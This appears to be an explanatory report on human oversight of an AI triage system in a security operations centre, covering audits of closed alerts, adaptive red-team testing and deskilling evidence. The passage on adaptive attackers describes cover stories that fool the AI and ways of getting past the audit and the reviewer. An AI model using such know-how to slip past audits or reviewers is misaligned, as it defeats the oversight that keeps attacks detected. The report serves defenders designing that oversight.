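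Rechecking a sample of the alerts the AI closed produces extra false alarms. At the unaided analysts' rate in Microsoft's trial, 100 sampled closures might produce 35 false alarms for a second reviewer to check. The second reviewer also needs to decide without seeing the AI's explanation, and to consult records that an attacker could not have written. Otherwise a cover story that fooled the AI may also fool both reviewers, who would then record the attack as a correct closure.

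### Reopening closed cases

New information can reveal old mistakes with much less work than sampling. Suppose the AI closed the 02:40 download on the accounts laptop as routine maintenance. Three weeks later, another company reports that intruders used the address the file came from. By then the AI has closed another 63,000 alerts, but a search for the address would take only minutes to find the laptop and any other machine that had contacted that address.

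This works only if the SOC has kept the original records, because the AI's summary may leave out the address.

When analysts confirm that the AI closed a case by mistake, they should search for similar closures. If the attacker's cover story mentioned overnight maintenance and a ticket number, analysts can reopen every case that the AI closed for the same reason or that cites the same ticket. Finding one mistake could then expose a whole campaign.

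These searches can't estimate the AI's error rate, because they find only attacks that somebody has already recognised. An intruder who uses a new address for each victim may never appear in anyone's report.

### Tests by an adaptive attacker

Audits of past closures can't show how the AI would handle an attacker who studies it and changes tactics. To test this, a SOC needs testers who try to get the AI to close alerts on their attacks and who learn from their failures. Their report should state how many tries they made and what feedback they received. Canale's attacker, which saw every verdict, succeeded more than twice as often against the smaller model when it could retry.

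Even if 30 independent test attacks all fail, the attacker's true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

Testers should attack the AI, the audit and the reviewer as one system, and record separately whether the AI closed the alert, whether the audit selected it and whether the reviewer recognised the attack. They should also know how often the SOC samples each type of closure, since the inspection games assume that a real attacker could find out. They should repeat the test for each new version of the model, because changes that fix old weaknesses can introduce others.

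Attacks that fool the AI make good planted cases because, unlike the cases in Microsoft's trial, they come with a real wrong verdict and the AI's explanation for it.

### Numbers that improve as oversight gets worse

Most SOCs already have figures on how their triage AI is doing, but the common ones can improve for bad reasons.

| Metric | A bad reason for it to improve |
|---|---|
| Closure rate (share of alerts the AI closes) | The AI closes more attacks |
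| Agreement rate (share of verdicts analysts accept) | Analysts stop checking |
| Time to close | Analysts skip the logs |
| Attacks found by audits (fewer looks better) | Reviewers stop recognising them |

AIDA would have ranked last of the six approaches tested if they had been judged by how many alerts they closed. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, while the others sent between 8.5% and 14%. But AIDA missed 3% of attacks, and the others missed between 40% and 70%. About 18% of the alerts came from attacks, so an AI that closed more than 82% of all alerts was bound to close some attacks.

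The *SIR-Bench* agent shows the same problem within a single system. It correctly dismissed 83% of false alarms about misconfigured systems but 61% of those about password guessing. A manager who looked only at the workload it removed would think it did better on misconfigurations, even though it missed the largest share of attacks there.

**Agreement rate.** Analysts who reviewed all 3,000 closures in the earlier example and corrected all five mistakes would agree with the AI 99.83% of the time, while analysts who approved everything unread would agree 100% of the time. The team that checked nothing would score higher, but the difference would be too small to notice.

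Counting how often people step in is no better by itself. *Learning About the Effects of Alert Uncertainty in Attack and Defend Decisions* (Aggarwal, Moisan and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which pairs of people played attacker and defender for 100 rounds. Defenders with no alerts defended in 63% of rounds, compared with 29% for those whose alerts were 90% accurate. The group with alerts could have been saving effort by defending at the right moments, or trusting the alerts too much. The total doesn't show which, because it doesn't show whether they defended in the rounds when an attack came.

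When the AI wrongly dismisses an attack in six seconds, the average time to close falls, so the mistake looks like an improvement. The time from an intruder's first action to their removal is a better measure, provided the SOC includes attacks it discovers months later.

The number of attacks that audits find falls if the AI improves, but also if reviewers get careless. If reviewers still catch as many planted attacks as before, a fall in real discoveries is more likely to mean that the AI has improved.

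### Do people lose skill when AI does the routine work?

Reviewers can correct the AI only while they can still judge a case without it. The best-known evidence that this ability fades comes from colonoscopy, where AI software highlights possible growths in the bowel on live video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the main results of the 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. Nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before they started using the AI, and in 22.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months after.

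The fall of six percentage points has a 95% range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

Nobody assigned the examinations at random, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas with or without the AI. The patients may also have differed between the two periods.

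A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
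| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the analysis accounted for differences between doctors.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to as low as about 23% or a rise to as high as about 31%, so they don't rule out a decline almost as large as the Polish one. Three of these six doctors also used the AI for only about 100 examinations each, which may be too few for skills to fade. Together, the studies make loss of skill a reasonable concern but don't establish that it happens.

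They are also a limited guide to SOCs. A doctor who uses this AI still performs the whole examination and looks at the same video, but analysts in the filtering arrangement never see the cases that the AI closes, so they lose much more practice. Doctors can also send tissue to a laboratory to learn whether they were right, whereas an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out. But analysts who spend less time on routine alerts see more difficult ones, which could sharpen their skills.

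A SOC can measure how its analysts' own judgment changes by planting attacks for them to assess without the AI's verdict, before it introduces the AI and again later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of attacks they catch, it would need about 290 planted attacks in each period. At one attack per analyst each working day, a team of four would take about three and a half months to assess that many, so the SOC would have to start well before it switched the AI on.
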